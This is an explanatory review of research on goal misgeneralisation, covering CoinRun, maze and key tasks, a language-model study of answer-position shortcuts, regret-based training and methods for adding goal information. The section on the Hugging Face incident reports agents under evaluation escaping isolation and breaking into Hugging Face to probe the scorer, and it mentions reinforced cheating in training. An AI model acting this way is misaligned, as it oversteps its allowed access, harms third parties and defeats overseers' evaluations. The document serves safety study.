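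A little variation helped much less in the maze with cheese than in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and gradually enlarged the region. As it grew, the agent did better on mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, but it kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. This may be because an agent that goes to the corner still ends up close to cheese a few squares away, so it loses little by following the proxy. In CoinRun, an agent that runs past a coin in the middle of the level usually misses it altogether.

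In the maze with a line, location is not a clue to the goal because the line appears in random places during training. At test, the agent has to choose between a yellow gem, which has the right colour, and a red line, which has the right shape. It went to the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where it had to pass through the line to reach the gem. The training reward fits both collecting lines and collecting yellow things, so the agent misgeneralised only if the designer wanted it to collect lines.

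The keys-and-chests task differs from the others because the proxy never perfectly matched the intended goal. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is a good strategy, and keys give the agent a target more often than chests do. When chests are scarce, half of the keys are useless and fetching them delays the reward, but the agent still fetched them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys shown in its inventory at the top of the screen, leaving chests unopened. The reward was much lower at test than in training, but the agent still opened chests along the way, so this failure is milder than ignoring the coin.

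### A harmful guide and needless questions

These four tasks were built to provoke the failure, so we can learn little from them about how often it happens. Shah and colleagues report one case that arose unintentionally. Other researchers had trained an agent to learn from companions in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot often led the agent through the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and to remember the order after the expert disappeared.

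At test time, Shah and colleagues replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always chose a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, collected repeated penalties, and scored far worse than a policy that moved at random. The agent received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information needed to detect the mistake. For contrast, they also turned the agent's view upside down, and it got stuck in one place. This capability failure did less damage because an agent that does nothing collects no penalties.

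In another example, the agent's own success caused the distribution shift. An agent on a grid earned 1 for each apple it collected and lost 1 whenever a monster caught it. It could also collect shields, which earned no reward but each destroyed one monster. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was usually sensible. In test episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters early on but kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. It still collected some apples, so its behaviour fell between the intended goal and a fixed preference for shields. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200.

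Goal misgeneralisation can also occur without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x + y - 3$. Every example had two unknown variables, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but it still asked a question when there were none. When told to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked for the value of 6 and gave the answer only after the user replied. The prompt contained a written instruction to answer once all the values were known, but none of the ten examples showed an expression that could be evaluated without asking a question.

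### Is the reward, the training data or the learner at fault?

Langosco and colleagues treat goal misgeneralisation as separate from reward misspecification because it can happen even when the reward is perfectly specified. An agent that exploits a misspecified reward scores well on that reward, whereas the CoinRun agent scores badly at test time on the reward it was trained to maximise. Shah and colleagues distinguish the two problems by the feedback, which is incorrect in reward misspecification and underspecified in goal misgeneralisation. AI safety researchers often call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

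The problem with this classification is that it depends on rewards the agent never received. Suppose one designer programs CoinRun to give a reward of 10 for reaching the coin, and another programs it to give 10 for reaching the right-hand end. As long as the coin is always at the end, both programs give the same rewards at the same moments, so the same training run would produce the same agent. If the coin is then moved and the agent still runs to the end, it fails by the first designer's reward and succeeds by the second's. If both designers wanted the agent to get the coin, the first has a case of goal misgeneralisation and the second has a misspecified reward, even though their agents are identical.

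The essay *Outer vs inner misalignment* proposes sorting failures by their causes instead. An agent's behaviour in a new environment depends on its training rewards and on how it generalises from them, so the essay separates failures caused mainly by incorrect training rewards from those caused mainly by inductive biases. By this standard, both CoinRun designers have the same problem, since neither gave a wrong reward during training. But the standard is only useful if someone can find the main cause, which is often hard in large systems.

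InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on how to steal from a grocery store, although its developers wanted it to be harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that training consisted mostly of innocent questions, on which "be informative" and "be informative unless it does harm" lead to the same answers, which would make this goal misgeneralisation. However, the raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred harmful answers to refusals. One of the model's developers guessed that the raters had disagreed. Without the ratings for harmful questions, Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided.

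Ngo and colleagues expect both routes to matter because they predict that an agent will tend to learn the goals that correlate most consistently with reward. Consistently wrong rewards can create such a correlation, and so can a coincidence in the environment, like the coin's position. More varied training would remove many coincidences, but some may hold almost everywhere. Acquiring resources, for instance, helps with so many tasks that training could reinforce it as a goal in its own right. Ngo and colleagues also describe goals about the feedback mechanism itself, such as maximising the number that a supervisor records. Correcting the reward function does not rule out such a goal, because it can earn high reward under any reward function.

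It makes little sense to blame misgeneralisation in CoinRun on the reward, the levels or the learner alone. Langosco and colleagues call it unavoidable in their CoinRun and maze tasks unless the learner's biases happen to match the intended behaviour. The rewards the agent never received in training become important when the designer tries to repair it. Once the training set includes levels with the coin away from the end, a program that rewards collecting the coin will teach the right goal, while one that rewards reaching the end will reinforce the wrong one.

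### Language models trained with the answer always in the same place

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, recreated the CoinRun situation for current language models. They turned school-level mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions with four options and used GRPO to train ten models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on 1,266 of them. The correct option was always A in one version of the training set and randomly placed in the other. The reward depended on the chosen option and the format of the response, but not on the reasoning. Every reward was correct, because models were rewarded for choosing A only when A was the right answer.

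On 135 new questions with the options shuffled, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered about 67% correctly after training with the correct answer in random positions. After training with the correct answer always at A, it chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right, about the same as guessing. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy dropped from 82% to 31%. Some models, including the larger Qwen models, remained accurate. Size alone did not predict which models would fail, since Llama 3.1-8B failed and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model largely did not.

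To check whether models with near-chance accuracy had forgotten how to do mathematics, Mishra and colleagues counted the responses in which the reasoning reached the right answer but the model chose a wrong option. In one of them, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that one drink cost 2 dollars more than another, which was option D, but chose A, which was 3. The table gives the share of all test responses with this mismatch. A language model judged the reasoning in all columns except the last, where a stricter automatic check looked for the correct number at the end of the reasoning.

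| Model | Random positions (%) | Always A (%) | Always A, then random (%) | Always A, strict check (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.4 | 42.7 | 25.4 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7 | 65.9 | 0.7 | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 2.2 | 29.1 | 11.1 | 15.6 |

A model that always chooses A gets about three-quarters of the shuffled questions wrong. So if the judge is right about Qwen2.5-3B, most of the model's wrong choices came after its reasoning had reached the correct answer. The strict check gives a much lower rate, so the exact rate is uncertain, but both measures rose sharply in the three models that learned the shortcut.

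This is also evidence of capability in Shah and colleagues' sense, because a model that works out the right answer but selects another option still has the skill it needs. Qwen2.5-3B's recovery also suggests this, since 200 further training steps with random positions brought the mismatch almost to zero. The comparison is weaker for the goal, because Shah and colleagues chose examples in which the model did well at some non-trivial task, such as following a guide past obstacles, whereas always choosing A takes no skill. One could equally describe it as a habit that overrides the model's reasoning.

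The habit sometimes carried over to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on random positions. In two of its three runs, it still chose A about 84% of the time after the further training. Mishra and colleagues also asked it to choose between a harmful career and an honest one. It picked the harmful option in 84% of 50 samples when that option was A and in none when it was B, so it was responding to position, not content. After the further training, it still picked the harmful option 70% of the time when that option was A. These tests are small, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option. But the results show that a model can keep a shortcut even when it does well on the original task.

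The training set-up probably made the shortcut easier to learn than it would be in ordinary RLVR. The correct answer was always A, and training began with responses that contained only a letter. A model couldn't work through the question in such a response, so choosing A was by far the easiest way to earn the reward. Responses included reasoning before the answer only in the last of three stages. The study shows that a current training method can produce this failure even when every reward is correct, but it doesn't show how often weaker coincidences in real training data have the same effect.

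### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation escaped the controls meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the automated scorer worked. The behaviour would fit a learned goal of passing the check instead of doing the task, but it doesn't establish that training rewards taught the agents that goal. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one training run had reinforced similar cheating, which "may have contributed". If it did, the reward in that run was misspecified, and this would not be a case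 of correct rewards fitting two goals. The agents also faced tasks that seemed impossible and adopted goals from one another, so the situation may explain much of their behaviour. The independent investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training. METR's questions for a fuller inquiry include whether investigators can trace such behaviour to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

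## Choosing training environments that separate the goal from its proxies

Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the agent's habit of running past it. The designers could do this because they already knew which proxy goal to expect. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies a kind of training that doesn't need this knowledge. A second algorithm searches for levels in which the current agent earns much less than it could, and the agent trains on those. A mouse that ignores the cheese in a maze does badly when the cheese isn't in its usual place, so the search should find those levels without anyone identifying the proxy.

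### Levels that separate two goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the intended goal. They call it $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls more than $C$ short of the best possible return under the intended goal.

Suppose the intended goal is for a mouse to reach the cheese, and the proxy is to reach the top-left corner. If the cheese is in the corner, the same shortest route reaches both, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse can go to the corner and stay there, which is perfect for the proxy but earns nothing under the intended goal. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy earns 0 under the intended goal, so the level is again non-distinguishing and the mouse can't learn from it which goal is right.

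A policy that pursues the proxy can still score well on a distinguishing level. In this example the proxy counts only the first visit to the corner, so a mouse that visits the corner and then fetches the cheese is also optimal for the proxy. The detour delays the cheese, so discounting lowers the mouse's true return, but only slightly.

The risk comes from a distribution shift in which distinguishing levels are rarer in training than in deployment. Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ the share in deployment. Goal misgeneralisation is most likely to go unnoticed when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and does the most damage when $\beta$ is close to 1.

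### Average return and worst-case regret

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed mix of training levels. The alternative relies on expected regret. If $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under the intended goal, its expected regret there is

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

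Minimax expected regret is the objective of making the largest regret as small as possible:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{\Lambda}\; G(\pi;\Lambda).$$

Here $\Lambda$ can be any mix of levels the designer can generate, and $G(\pi;\Lambda)$ is the average regret over that mix. This amounts to a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the levels where that policy has the most regret.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each objective. Both theorems concern policies within some tolerance of the optimum, because real training stops short of the exact optimum. Suppose the tolerance is 0.01, returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1% of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy is optimal in the other 99% of levels and loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average return is at most $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ below the best. Training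 for average return may therefore stop at this policy. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the policy loses more than 0.8 in each, its average return in deployment is more than $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ below the best.

The result for minimax regret assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.01 of that has a regret of at most 0.01 in each level, and therefore on any mix of levels, including the deployment mix. The proof doesn't depend on what the proxy is, so the guarantee also covers proxies that nobody has thought of. The deployment levels must be among those the adversary can choose. If the adversary only finds a mix whose regret is within 0.05 of the worst mix's, the bound grows to 0.06.

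The theorem about average return shows only that misgeneralisation is possible, because it doesn't model the learner's inductive biases. The lemma of Friedl and colleagues has the same limitation, but the theorem also covers a proxy that training penalises only rarely. The comparison between the two objectives is also uneven, because coming within 0.01 of the optimum in every level is much harder than doing so on average, and the theorems don't show that training can achieve it.

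Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove a converse, that any policy within 0.01 of optimal under every possible mix of levels must be within 0.01 of the best worst-case regret. Other training methods may find such a policy, but it will always meet the minimax objective to within the same 0.01.

### Two ways the worst case can mislead

An adversary that minimises the agent's return fails because the lowest returns come from levels that nobody can solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in mazes with cheese. For most training mixes, about 80% of the levels the adversary collected had no path to the cheese, compared with 18% of ordinary levels with the cheese in the corner. The agents did badly even in ordinary levels. Maximising regret avoids this problem, because a level in which the best possible return is 0 also has a regret of 0.

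Regret has a related weakness when the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose some levels have two identical doors with cheese behind one, and the mouse can open only one. Choosing at random gives a regret of 0.5 whichever door is right, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. A policy can then have a regret of up to 0.5 in every other level without raising its worst case. If deployment consists of mazes where the cheese is in plain view, the bound on the shortfall rises from 0.01 to 0.51, and a policy that pursues a proxy goal could easily stay within it.

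Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, found the same effect in training. Once the agent reaches the regret bound everywhere, the adversary keeps choosing levels on which regret can't fall further, and learning stalls although the agent could still improve on others. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, keeps the worst-case guarantee and continues learning on the remaining levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that a similar refinement could close the gap, but they did not test one.

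### Three procedures for picking levels

The standard method, domain randomisation, trains the agent in each round on a new batch of levels sampled from a fixed generator, so the share of distinguishing levels stays at $\alpha$ throughout.

Robust prioritised level replay adds a buffer, which held 4,096 levels in these experiments. In about two-thirds of rounds, it samples new levels from the same generator, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps those with the highest regret. It trains the agent only in the remaining rounds, using levels drawn from the buffer, and updates the regret estimates for those levels. The agent can therefore train many times on a distinguishing level that the generator produces only once.

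ACCEL (adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels) does all this and also edits the levels it has just used for training. It makes 12 small random changes to each, such as adding a wall, removing one or moving the mouse's starting point, and keeps the edited version if its regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits never moved the cheese away from the corner, so ACCEL could make many variants of a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one.

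Both regret-based methods need an estimate of regret, and exact regret depends on the best possible return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that this is intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared two estimators:

- The max-latest estimator takes the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level and subtracts its current average return there. It works in any environment.
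- The oracle-latest estimator replaces that highest achieved return with the true maximum, which a graph algorithm computes from the layout of the maze. It shows what better estimates would make possible, but few realistic tasks allow it.

The max-latest estimator can miss the failure that matters most. If a mouse always goes to the corner and has never reached the cheese in some level, its highest and current returns there are both 0, so the estimated regret is 0. With a discount factor of 0.999 and a shortest path of 20 steps, the true regret is $0.999^{19} \approx 0.98$. The estimate becomes useful after the mouse first stumbles on the cheese.

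### Results in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three simplified versions of the earlier maze and key tasks. In each, they varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the agents on distinguishing levels.

| Task | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share that domain randomisation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
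| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese placed anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests, using up a key each time | Collect keys | 10 keys and 3 chests, instead of 3 keys and 10 chests | About 10% |

When agents trained with domain randomisation failed, they still did well in ordinary levels and earned high returns for the proxy goal in levels that distinguish it from the true goal. This suggests goal misgeneralisation rather than a capability failure.

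Regret-based methods often generalised correctly with lower shares of distinguishing levels. In the cheese-in-the-corner task, all of them did so when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did with fewer. With two exceptions in the keys-and-chests task, the adversary picked distinguishing levels more often than the generator produced them, as the theory predicts.

The strongest combination, ACCEL with the oracle-latest estimator, was robust in all three tasks at every non-zero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. At that share, by a rough count from the published settings, the generator would produce only about 16 distinguishing levels in a whole run of either cheese task. Much of the robustness probably comes from ACCEL's ability to make variants of these levels.

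Every other combination had a share below which it failed, although the theorem sets no such limit. The theorem assumes an adversary that can always find the worst levels, but these adversaries could only select or edit levels that the generator had already produced. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues moved only the cheese, keeping the walls and the mouse's starting point fixed, they found positions where even some robust-looking agents did not collect it.

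They also limited the cheese in the distinguishing levels to a square region around the corner, much as Langosco and colleagues had. When they tested the agents with cheese anywhere in the maze, domain randomisation did badly for every region size. The regret-based methods increased the share of these levels in training, which in some cases was enough for the agent to learn to find cheese across the whole maze.

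The regret-based methods take longer to run because the adversary has to try out levels before choosing them. A run of either cheese task took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 for domain randomisation. Domain randomisation can also be trained for more steps. In the dish task, with 0.1% distinguishing levels, it gradually stopped misgeneralising after the usual 200 million steps. With lower shares, even 1.5 billion steps did not bring its performance up to what most regret-based methods had reached in 200 million.

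The shares in the table depend on the task and on how prominent the proxy was. In the dish task, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded the dish only once, all the methods, including domain randomisation, were fairly robust even at low shares. A designer therefore can't assume that 1% or 10% is a safe amount for a new environment.

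### When bad regret estimates make things worse

In the keys-and-chests environment, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomisation. Distinguishing levels contain only three chests, which makes high returns hard to reach by chance, so the agent's highest return is often far below the true maximum.

Suppose an agent has never opened more than one chest in a level with ten keys and three chests. The max-latest estimate of its regret is about $1 - 1 = 0$, although the true regret is close to 2. In an ordinary level with three keys and ten chests, the same agent might once have opened three chests and now open two on average, which gives an estimated regret of 1. The adversary will therefore select the ordinary level, where the agent has less to learn. Prioritised replay has the same bias, but the effect seems to have been worse for ACCEL because it also fills its buffer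 with variants of the wrongly selected levels.

Researchers are still working on better estimates of regret, for example in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026). *Dreaming in Code* instead uses a learnability score, which favours levels that the agent solves sometimes but not reliably. This score doesn't require knowing the best possible return, but it could miss the same levels as the max-latest estimator, because a distinguishing level has zero learnability if the mouse never reaches the cheese there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralisation.

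### Why the simple proxy comes first

Agents trained on few levels that distinguish the intended goal from its proxy may learn to pursue the proxy before the goal. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) followed an agent through training in a version of the cheese-in-the-corner task without inner walls. The grid was small enough for them to compute regret exactly. In one run, the cheese was in the corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The agent first moved up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese was. It then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and only later went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each change, while an estimate of the policy's complexity rose.

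Their explanation comes from a theory of Bayesian learning in neural networks. After $n$ trajectories, an idealised learner favours the policy with the lowest value of approximately

$$nG + \lambda \log n,$$

where $G$ is the policy's average regret and $\lambda$ measures its complexity. A simple policy with more regret can win at first, but its regret counts for more as $n$ grows. If $\Delta G$ is its extra regret and $\Delta\lambda$ the extra complexity of the better policy, the switch comes at the $n^*$ for which

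$$\frac{n^*}{\log n^*} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta G}.$$

This formula suggests why rare distinguishing levels have so little effect. A policy that loses 0.5 in each distinguishing level, and nothing elsewhere, has an average regret of $0.5\alpha$. If the complexity difference is 20 (an invented figure), the switch comes after roughly 3,200 trajectories when 10% of levels are distinguishing and 43,000 when 1% are. An adversary that raises the share of distinguishing levels should make the switch happen earlier.

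This application goes beyond what Elliott and colleagues tested, because they used an ordinary policy-gradient algorithm and no adversary. They also acknowledge that it is unknown exactly how their idealised learner relates to training by gradient steps. But their results fit the finding that longer training with domain randomisation helps at moderately low shares and hardly at all at very low ones.

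### What the designer has to supply

The designer doesn't need to know the proxy, but does need a way to generate distinguishing levels. If the generator never produces one and the edits can't create one, the adversary has none to select. Abdel Sadek and colleagues confirmed this by changing ACCEL's edits. When edits could move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL filled its buffer with distinguishing levels and prevented misgeneralisation, even when the generator always put the cheese in the corner.

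Whether training separates the goal from its proxy therefore depends largely on what can vary between levels. A designer who lets the editor move walls but not the cheese excludes the levels where the goal and the proxy differ, perhaps without noticing. The guarantee would still hold for the remaining levels, but deployment could include others. Simulators and learned models of the environment can widen the range of levels, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest. If no available level separates the two goals, an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly has no regret on any level the adversary can choose, so a better way of choosing levels won't help.

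The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels, which are often unusual cases that the reward's designer didn't consider. If it is wrong there, a regret-maximising adversary can make the problem worse. In the earlier example of code labelled by an engineer, a model that correctly reports a bug the engineer missed will have high measured regret. The adversary will then select more code of that kind, and training will concentrate on the engineer's mistakes.

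Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that later methods could treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) makes a related suggestion for future work, which is to minimise the worst-case regret over different assumptions about how closely the written reward correlates with the true one. Methods such as prioritised level replay could then sample these assumptions as they now sample levels. This would be similar to choosing robustly among the reward functions that fit the data.

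Low regret is also an imperfect measure of safety. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that a policy can fall well short of the best possible result and still do more good than harm. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value $V^{\emptyset}$ is the value of what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and the orthogonal value $V^{\perp}$ is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. For a number $\eta$ between 0 and 1, performance $V$ is $\eta$-catastrophic if

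$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta)V^{\emptyset}.$$

Suppose the best possible value is 1, the baseline is 0.6 and the orthogonal value is 0.1. An agent with a regret of 0.3 achieves 0.7, which is better than having no agent. The proxy-seeking policy in the earlier calculation, with a regret of 0.72, would achieve only 0.28, which is 64% of the way down from the baseline to the orthogonal value. In the cheese tasks, the baseline is 0 because nothing happens if the mouse stays out of the maze, so a mouse that never finds the cheese achieves nothing but does no harm. Those experiments can show whether a training method prevents an agent from pursuing the wrong goal, but not whether it prevents the agent from doing damage.

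## Giving the agent further information about the intended goal

If a designer can reward a CoinRun agent only in levels where the coin is at the right-hand end, information about the intended goal has to come from elsewhere. A person could supply it by answering a question or taking over the controls. The designer might also use a language model to judge the agent's behaviour or guess the purpose of a demonstration. If the agent is itself a language model, the designer can also put the information in its training prompts.

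### Finding several explanations and choosing one

Ordinary training finds one explanation of the data, often the simplest. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, instead train a network to find several, then use a few extra labels to choose among them. Their method, DivDis, classifies images and text without reinforcement learning, but it addresses the same ambiguity. If every labelled picture shows either a cow on grass or a camel on sand, a classifier can label them all correctly using either the animal or the background. Labelling one picture of a cow on sand would show which one the classifier should use.

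DivDis gives one network two or more output layers, called heads, and trains every head to label the training pictures correctly. The heads also make predictions $y_1$ and $y_2$ for unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Training reduces the mutual information between these predictions, which measures how much one reveals about the other:

$$I(y_1;y_2)=\sum_{y_1,y_2}p(y_1,y_2)\log_2\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}.$$

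If DivDis rewarded only disagreement, a second head could use the same background as the first and reverse its answer on the new pictures. DivDis therefore penalises mutual information between the heads' predictions, which is as high for exact opposites as for exact copies. A person then labels the unlabelled pictures on which the heads disagree most (16 in most experiments), and DivDis keeps the most accurate head.

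In one test, each picture paired a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or a truck, and in training each digit always appeared with the same type of vehicle. On new combinations, three standard methods did no better than guessing, while DivDis was right more than 75% of the time. One label was enough to identify the better head. In another test, the task was to tell water birds from land birds, and every training picture had a matching background. On the hardest combination of bird and background, DivDis reached 82.4% accuracy, compared with 34.8% for two networks trained independently. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two fine-tuning methods did with 128.

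Each training step takes about twice the usual computation. A more demanding requirement is a supply of unlabelled examples in which the animal does not appear against its usual background, and the proportion of such examples matters. The table shows the mutual information between a head that classifies by the animal and one that classifies by the background, assuming that each head predicts "cow" half the time.

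| Share of unlabelled pictures on which the two heads agree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 25% | 0.19 |
| 0% | 1 |

When the background shortcut is right on 50% of the unlabelled images, DivDis favours this pair of heads. At 0%, where every cow stands on sand and every camel on grass, it penalises the pair as heavily as two identical heads. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) confirmed the pattern experimentally in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. DivDis did best when the shortcut was right on half of the unlabelled data, while D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement directly, did best when the shortcut was always wrong. Accuracy fell by up to 30 points as the share of data on which the shortcut was right moved away from each method's best value.

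Switching from the best network architecture or earlier training to the second best lowered performance by up to 20 points, and learning more than two explanations brought no meaningful improvement. Benoit and colleagues assumed a perfect choice among the explanations found, so these losses came from learning the explanations, not from choosing between them. Extra labels can't select an explanation that the network never learned. A designer who doesn't know the shortcut will also find it hard to check how often it works in the unlabelled data, which makes it hard to decide which method to use.

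### One human choice in CoinRun

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to reinforcement learning with an algorithm called ACE. The agent first trained in levels with the coin at the right-hand end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin in random places, without receiving any reward. From the images it had collected, ACE produced two reward functions that fitted the training data, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose the correct function by comparing an image that scored highly under each. The agent then trained for 100,000 steps in levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

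The table gives results on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The "prudent" agent maximised the average of the two rewards without asking anyone.

| Agent | Reached the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of moving and jumping right | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42 |
| ACE agent after the human choice | 71.70 |

Armstrong and colleagues say this solves the CoinRun problem and is a more than fourfold improvement. The fourfold figure compares the agents' gains over the random mixture, which were 16.20 percentage points for ACE and 3.63 for the standard agent. ACE's rate of reaching the coin was 12.57 percentage points higher than the standard agent's, but it still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The paper has no result for an agent trained on the true reward in the same levels, so the remaining failures could come from a slightly wrong goal or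 from monsters and lava.

Unlike the standard agent, the ACE agent had also practised in the new kind of level. A comparison with an agent that practised there with "go right" as its reward would have shown how much the practice contributed. The ACE agent turned back for coins that the standard agent ignored, which is better evidence of a changed goal than the percentages alone. But ACE is proprietary, and its makers tested it themselves, on one game.

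Averaging the two rewards helped because an agent can achieve both goals by collecting the coin and then carrying on to the right. In the earlier ferry example, the robot had to choose between the ferry and walking, so averaging the rewards could not have satisfied both candidate goals.

### Asking an expert in unfamiliar situations

An agent with the wrong goal could still avoid mistakes if it noticed that something had changed and asked for help. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this in CoinRun. They trained one agent on levels with the coin at the right-hand end and a second, the "expert", on levels with the coin in random places. They then ran the first agent in 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. Whenever it asked for help, the expert chose its next action.

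In one version, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold, such as the 20th percentile of the values recorded in training. Four other measures of uncertainty about actions worked about equally well. All five improved on acting alone, even when the agent asked very rarely. However, the agent mostly asked after it had already passed the coin and reached the right-hand wall.

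The frequency of the requests also suggests that the misplaced coin hardly affected the agent's confidence. With the threshold at the 20th percentile, the agent makes requests on 20% of training steps by construction, and it made them on close to 20% of steps in the new levels too.

Trinh and colleagues next used an anomaly detector, a network that learns what training observations look like and flags unusual ones. It worked better on the agent's internal representation of the scene than on the raw image. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as the better version of the detector, and clearly better than the five action-based methods. Random requests fall throughout the level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin.

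To find out how much a good strategy could achieve, they trained a controller in the test levels to choose at each step between the agent's action and the expert's. This isn't practical, since it needs rewards from the levels where the agent is meant to do without them. A controller given the image chose the expert's action on 11.4% of steps with a coin present and on none without one. A controller given only the agent's internal features chose it on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where the coin often lay. Both controllers did far better than all the other methods and better than the expert alone.

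Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. Their evidence is indirect, because ledges may have been easier for the second controller to use. Langosco and colleagues also had some evidence that their agent did not ignore coins entirely. But if Trinh and colleagues are right, no measure of uncertainty computed from those features can reliably prompt the agent to ask about the coin.

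The experiment also did not account for the effort of giving help. The expert was another program, and the agent received no penalty for requesting help. A human supervisor who had to take over on a random tenth of all steps would have to follow the whole run.

### Feedback from a language model

A language model can review more of an agent's behaviour than a person has time to. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) used feedback from a language model in the maze with cheese. Like Langosco and colleagues, they varied the size of the region around the top right corner where the cheese appeared during training.

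The researchers paused training after 50 million of 75 million steps and showed GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, 300 examples of the agent's behaviour. They asked how the agent might fail elsewhere, and 80% of the model's answers mentioned that training did not separate the cheese from its location. They then ran the agent in 158 mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, formed about 1,800 pairs of attempts, and had GPT-4 judge which attempt in each pair was better. It tended to choose whichever attempt came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model on these preferences and used it in place of the original reward for the last 25 million steps, in the original kind of maze.

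In mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, the new reward improved performance for seven of the ten region sizes, most at size 4, and made no difference for the other three. It did not help at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner, because the agent trained on the new reward only in the original mazes. With large regions, the ordinary agent already did fairly well, which left little to improve.

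GPT-4 could supervise the agent without being good at the task. It solved only 5 of 50 mazes, all of them needing three moves or fewer, but correctly judged whether a given path reached the cheese in 77 of 100 cases, where guessing would have been right half the time. The labels still contained many errors. As with checkers for language models, such errors do more harm if the agent can learn to exploit them.

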